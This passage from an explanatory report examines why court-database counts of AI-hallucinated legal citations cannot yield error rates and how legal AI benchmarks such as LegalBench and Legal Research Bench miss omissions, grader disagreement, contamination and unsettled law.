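It is harder to say how often legal products are involved. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and only 117 of them name a tool. In most of the others, Charlotin lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Of the 117, about 57 name ChatGPT or other GPT models, and 30 to 40 name legal products such as CoCounsel and Lexis.

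These numbers don't show which products are more reliable, since a popular tool can appear more often even if it makes errors less often. A named tool also may not have produced the errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another 2026 appeal, the lawyer named the legal products Casetext and vLex among the sources, and the court didn't determine which source had produced the errors.

### Why the counts aren't an error rate

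Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings were written with AI or how many citations they contain, and nobody has either figure. Social Science Space notes that the 719 cases Charlotin had listed by then could be a tiny share of American litigation. It adds that the total would probably still be relatively small even with the cases that courts had missed, but nobody can check this.

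The count of errors is also incomplete. An error enters the database only if an opponent, clerk or judge notices it, the judge discusses it in a decision, and someone finds that decision. Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider opponents and court staff badly placed to check filings for errors.

Different searches of the same country's decisions also give different totals. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's US count with the number of decisions carrying a warning about unverified citations on Lexis and Westlaw.

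| Source | Total | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 |

Federal courts account for at least two-thirds of the decisions in each row, yet Hicks points out that the vast majority of American cases are filed in state courts. Many errors in state courts may never reach any of the three lists, because federal records are in one place and easier to search. It is also possible that AI errors are more common in federal court, but the difference in records is a simpler explanation.

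Even a complete count of bad filings wouldn't reveal whether the models were improving. Suppose people write $N$ filings with AI, each with $n$ citations, and don't check them. Let $d$ be the share of flawed filings that a court notices and writes about. With $p$ again the chance that a citation is false, the earlier formula for independent errors gives an expected number of decisions of

$$N\,d\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr].$$

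The numbers in the next table are invented, but two of the error rates are close to real ones. The GPT-3.5 models had an error rate of about 25% when drafting documents, and GPT-5.1's was slightly above 5%.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Citations per filing | 8 | 12 |
| Share of citations that are false | 25% | 5% |
| Filings with at least one false citation | about 900 | about 9,200 |
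| Share of those that courts write about | 1% | 3% |
| Court decisions | 9 | about 276 |

The error rate per citation falls by four-fifths, but the number of flawed filings rises tenfold and the number of decisions rises about thirtyfold. The number of flawed filings would fall only if the use of AI less than doubled. In practice errors cluster, so both years would have fewer flawed filings than the formula predicts, but flawed filings and decisions could still increase while the error rate falls.

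We don't know how closely this example resembles the past three years. AI use has grown. Hicks reports a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase alone is far too small to explain a doubling of daily US entries. But the survey doesn't measure how many documents each person drafts with AI, and it leaves out self-represented litigants, who account for most of the entries.

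The steady pace of new entries in 2026 is just as ambiguous. Better models or more careful filers could be offsetting wider use. Judges could have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them, or Charlotin and the people who send him cases could be finding a smaller share of the decisions.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make US courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would make the count depend less on volunteers, but it would probably miss most of the known cases. In 2025, by Langham's count, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 US entries and referred 59 to disciplinary authorities. Many of the others ended with a warning or no recorded penalty. The reports also wouldn't include filings in which AI was used without error, which are needed to calculate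 an error rate.

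## What do legal benchmarks miss?

Court decisions about false citations can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. A benchmark avoids this problem by testing every model on the same fixed set of questions. But the best-known legal benchmarks mostly use questions with short answers that are easy to grade, and a model can do well on them while giving advice that a lawyer couldn't use.

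### Exam scores and research answers

LegalBench, released in 2023, has 162 tasks, including spotting legal issues, recalling rules and applying them to facts. One question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements, and the expected answer is Rule 4. In Vals AI's LegalBench ranking of October 13, 2026, the top models were Claude Fable 5 (88.6%), Claude Fable 5.1 (88.5%) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.3%). GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, scored 80.5%.

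LexGLUE, from 2022, consists of classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as predicting which human rights a court found a state had violated, so it doesn't test legal writing. The American bar exam combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites an estimate that put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile on the exam overall but only the 42nd on the essays. It also cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but didn't improve their essays.

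A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model invents cases, because the model only picks from the answers given. So GPT-4 Turbo's 80% on LegalBench is compatible with the 58% error rate that Dahl and colleagues found when they asked ChatGPT 4 about randomly chosen federal cases.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen et al., 2026) tested something closer to a lawyer's work. Fifteen attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 open-ended questions on US law, each with a reference answer and a list of about nine criteria. The benchmark tested thirteen models, all released between February and June 2026, with access to web and case law search. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion and every link led to the cited authority. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, answering 42.9% of the questions correctly with tools and 8.7% without them.

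Eleven of these models also appear in the LegalBench ranking, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two tests is −0.44, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the models in the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4% on LegalBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.6%, but Gemini gave fully correct research answers only half as often. The negative correlation could be due to chance, since there are few models and their LegalBench scores are within about five points of each other. Still, LegalBench would have been a poor guide for choosing among these eleven models for research.

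### Questions in the training data

Anyone can download LegalBench, so newer models may have learned some of its answers in training. Part of the eight-point gain since GPT-4 Turbo could therefore come from memorized answers, and the scores alone can't show how much.

New questions avoid contamination from memorized answers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a mock exam with three new questions written by three Thai bar examiners. Eight models and 42 law students took the exam, and the examiners didn't know that any of the answers came from models. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15. Memorized answers can't have inflated this score, but the result doesn't show how much contamination inflates other scores, because the models didn't also answer old questions.

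Another solution is to keep the questions secret. Drozdov and colleagues published only five of their 413. But outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret test. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, and a model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet, so up to 14% of the tasks in the earlier version may have been impossible to pass.

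### What an answer leaves out

Most error counts cover only what an answer says, not what it leaves out. Magesh and colleagues, for instance, score a true answer as correct even if it covers only part of the question. A memo can omit an exception or an adverse decision even if every statement in it is true.

Grading answers against a list of required points can reveal omissions. Across the 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, 27% of answers were fully correct and 29.5% missed at least one of the most important criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed the check on sources. The remaining 39% or so missed only lesser criteria, though many of these required a particular statute or controlling case. Some answers will have missed a criterion by getting a point wrong rather than leaving it out, so these figures don't measure omissions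 alone.

One of the public questions concerns a Virginia freight company that leased two refrigerated trailers. Both broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the freight company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but missed one of the 12 grading criteria. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the points. A search for invented cases would probably have found no problem in any of the three answers.

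Models gave fully correct answers to 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the other questions, and every model showed this gap. This is relevant to adverse cases, because a lawyer who finds only the favorable authorities in a conflict will misjudge the client's position.

When a benchmark scores answers against a list of criteria, an answer that meets them all and adds a false statement can still pass, as long as its links work. This scoring therefore favors long answers, while counting false statements works against them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320 words, compared with 536 for the attorneys' model answers, and models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher. Drozdov and colleagues attribute this mainly to ability, since GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words. To catch both omissions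 and false statements, a benchmark would have to check for required points and also check every claim.

### One prompt and one run

Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once per question, so their results can't show how much a model's answers vary. Suppose a model has probability $p_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly. Its expected score on $N$ questions is the average of the $p_i$, but its chance of being right $k$ times in a row is

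$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}.$$

An accuracy score doesn't show how consistently a model answers the same question. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right scores 50%, and so does one that has an even chance on every question. Over three tries, the consistent model is right every time on 50% of questions and the erratic one on 12.5%. A law firm could learn which subjects the consistent model gets wrong and avoid using it for those, but it couldn't rely on the erratic one for any subject.

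In the 2023 study of federal cases, ChatGPT 4 often gave contradictory answers when asked twice about a case's holding. Vals AI submitted each question to each product at least three times in its 2025 comparison with lawyers to reduce this variation. Repetition makes the average score steadier, but a client usually sees only one answer.

Real clients also leave out facts, and a good lawyer asks for them. Vals AI answered no follow-up questions from either the products or the lawyers. One of its questions named the wrong jurisdiction by accident. The lawyers and three of the four products identified the mistake and answered under the right law, but Vals AI dropped the question because the error was unintentional. Tests that include such mistakes on purpose would be more realistic. TaxLab, which withholds facts until the agent asks for them, and the 2026 test with simulated legal aid clients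 are steps toward more realistic testing.

### Which mistakes do the most harm?

A wrong deadline can lose the case, which is much worse than the few minutes a reader may waste on a wrong paragraph number. *LexAgentHallu* labels these errors separately, but its headline rate counts a run with one wrong paragraph number the same as a run with ten errors of various kinds. Drozdov and colleagues weight each criterion from one to three, but the weights affect only their partial-credit score and reflect a point's importance to the answer, which can differ from its importance to the client.

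Adding up points can also hide a disqualifying error. Nagl describes a Polish study of an exam for a public procurement appeals board, in which one model graded three judgments written by another. The grading model had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends deciding before grading which errors should fail an answer regardless of what else it gets right. For legal advice, a missed filing deadline would be an obvious example.

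### How well do graders agree?

Lawyers often disagree about how good a legal answer is. Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 exam scripts on an 18-point scale. The graders had a sample solution but no guide for allocating points, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average.

Several benchmarks measure this disagreement and then test whether a language model can replace the human graders. *LEXam* (2025) uses Swiss law exams, *GreekBarBench* (2025) uses the Greek bar exam, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) uses questions about statutes. The table gives Cohen's kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale but can handle more than two graders. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

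| Benchmark | Between people | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | Kappa 0.64 (attorneys) | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 with the attorneys' majority |
| LEXam | Weighted kappa 0.49 (three experts) | Closer than each expert to the other two's average on 68% to 74% of answers |
| GreekBarBench | Alpha 0.74 (two lawyers) | Ranked models about as the lawyers did |
| Beyond Case Law | Kappa 0.88 (two of the authors) | Same verdict on 88.3% of answers |
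| Thai bar questions | Alpha 0.36 (three examiners) | Alpha 0.77 among three models |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, because the scales and tasks differ. Even within a row, the model can look better than it is. In Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of 341 criteria, while pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4%. Nagl points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and a majority is easier to match than one person, because it smooths out individual quirks. When three attorneys split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the share of criteria $s$ on which they split must satisfy

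$$1-\tfrac{2}{3}s=0.834,$$

which gives about 25%. If GPT-5.4 matched the majority no more often on those criteria than on the unanimous ones, it would have agreed with any single attorney on roughly 81% to 87% of criteria. That makes it about as good a grader as another attorney, which is still a respectable result.

Small grading errors matter more when an answer has to meet every criterion. As a grader, GPT-5.4 failed about a tenth of the criteria that the attorneys' majority passed. If those mistakes were independent, only about 38% of flawless answers graded on nine criteria would get full credit. The mistakes evidently cluster in the same answers, because GPT-5.4's overall verdict matched the majority's on 39 of 45 answers.

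A model judge can also be consistently too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, human graders accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers and the model judge accepted 62%, mostly because it rejected answers that were right but lacked detail. Such a judge could still rank models correctly, but it would overstate their error rates by about ten points.

Better grading criteria may not solve every problem with legal benchmarks. Nagl reports an experiment called JudgmentBench, in which attorneys graded answers that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. When they scored the same kind of answers against criteria, the correlation was 0.15. But pairwise comparison doesn't show whether even the better answer is safe to use, so it is more suitable for ranking answers than for measuring error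 rates.

### Where the law is unsettled

The low agreement among the Thai examiners came from a single question. Some candidates reached the right result but didn't name the section with the decisive exception, and the official grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. On the other two questions, the examiners' alpha was 0.75.

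Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the same answers. Twenty-two scored the disputed answers roughly as the two more generous examiners did, and none reproduced the stricter reading. High agreement among model judges can therefore mean that their scores all reflect the same side of a reasonable disagreement. Choosing the judge that best matches a panel of experts makes this problem worse, because it favors the majority's view.

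The examiners disagreed about grading, and lawyers also disagree about the law itself. Drozdov and colleagues avoided this by including only questions whose answers attorneys could agree on. They acknowledge that this excludes strategy and judgment under uncertainty, which are much of what clients pay for.

Whether courts disagree is often a factual question, so a benchmark can test it. Legal Research Bench has 27 questions about consensus or disagreement among courts. Models got 17.9% of these fully right, the lowest rate of the ten question types, although with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 28%.

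For questions with more than one defensible answer, Nagl draws on German exam law, which forbids examiners from marking a well-argued, defensible solution as wrong. A benchmark could follow the same rule by giving credit for identifying the dispute, citing the authorities on each side and reasoning soundly, whichever conclusion the answer reaches. If a defensible view on one issue means that a later issue doesn't arise, the answer shouldn't lose points for skipping the later issue. A person should review any position the grading criteria don't cover. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on defensible alternatives, so for now such questions need human graders.

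### How the choice of questions sets the rate

How reliable a model looks on a benchmark can depend on the subjects and types of question the benchmark covers. In Legal Research Bench, the same models gave fully correct answers to 44.2% of the questions on health law and 14.9% of those on family law. In the 2024 Stanford test, GPT-4 hallucinated on 57% of the factual questions and 9% of those with a false premise.

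Filtering questions can have an even larger effect. *LexAgentHallu* kept only the closed-ended questions that six other models had failed on every try, which helps explain why even its best agent erred in 89% of runs.

Some benchmarks barely test the situations that lawyers worry about most. Of the 317 questions in the benchmark that Das and colleagues used, 13 have a false premise and three depend on the place or date, so its headline rates barely reflect how models handle law that has changed. GPT-5 with keyword search did much worse on a legal expert's new questions about the civil code, which included many more false premises. But the model's share of flawed answers also rose from 10.2% to 30.8% on general research questions alone, so who writes the questions, and how, seems to have mattered more than the mix of categories.

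Vendors also influence the published record, because Vals AI tests their products only with their consent. Some vendors signed up for legal research in its first study but chose not to take part when legal research became a separate study. A company that expects a poor result has a reason to stay out, so the published scores probably overstate how well products across the market perform. Companies may also stay out for other reasons, such as a test that doesn't suit their product.

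Results also go out of date quickly, as the Stanford study's did before its final publication. Drozdov and colleagues reported a top score of 42.9% in October 2026, and by November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* ranking with 55.8%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same questions, but most of the rise probably comes from newer models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now take months to master tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

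### What benchmarks do well

Despite these gaps, benchmarks let researchers change one thing at a time. Across 13 models, each run with and without tools, tools raised the share of fully correct answers by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Researchers can't measure this effect from court filings, because nobody controls which tools people use.

Giving every model the same questions also makes comparisons more precise. Drozdov and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one model passed and the other failed. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude failed, a difference that could easily be chance. Only two of the 12 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking differed clearly. The November ranking is even closer at the top, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Opus 5 by one question. Its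 score of 55.8% corresponds to 116 correct answers on the benchmark's 208-question test set, and their 55.3% corresponds to 115.

Newer benchmarks fix some of the older ones' weaknesses. Demir and Canbaz check each claim against the full text of a court decision. *PLawBench* (2026) and *LexRubric* (2026), two Chinese benchmarks, each have more than 12,000 criteria from legal experts, according to Nagl. Such expert work takes a lot of time. Legal Research Bench took attorneys about four hours per question, or roughly 1,650 hours in total.

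Harvey's benchmark asks agents to produce finished legal work from a set of documents. In Vals AI's results of October 30, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon came first. It met 96.3% of the individual criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks, because a task requires every criterion. If failures were independent, a task with about 35 criteria would produce exactly that gap:

$$0.963^{35}\approx 0.27.$$

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 96%, and a critic could truthfully say that the best model fails almost three-quarters of the time. The higher figure is a better guide to how much work remains for a lawyer who will review the draft anyway, while the lower one is more useful to someone who plans to file the document unread.
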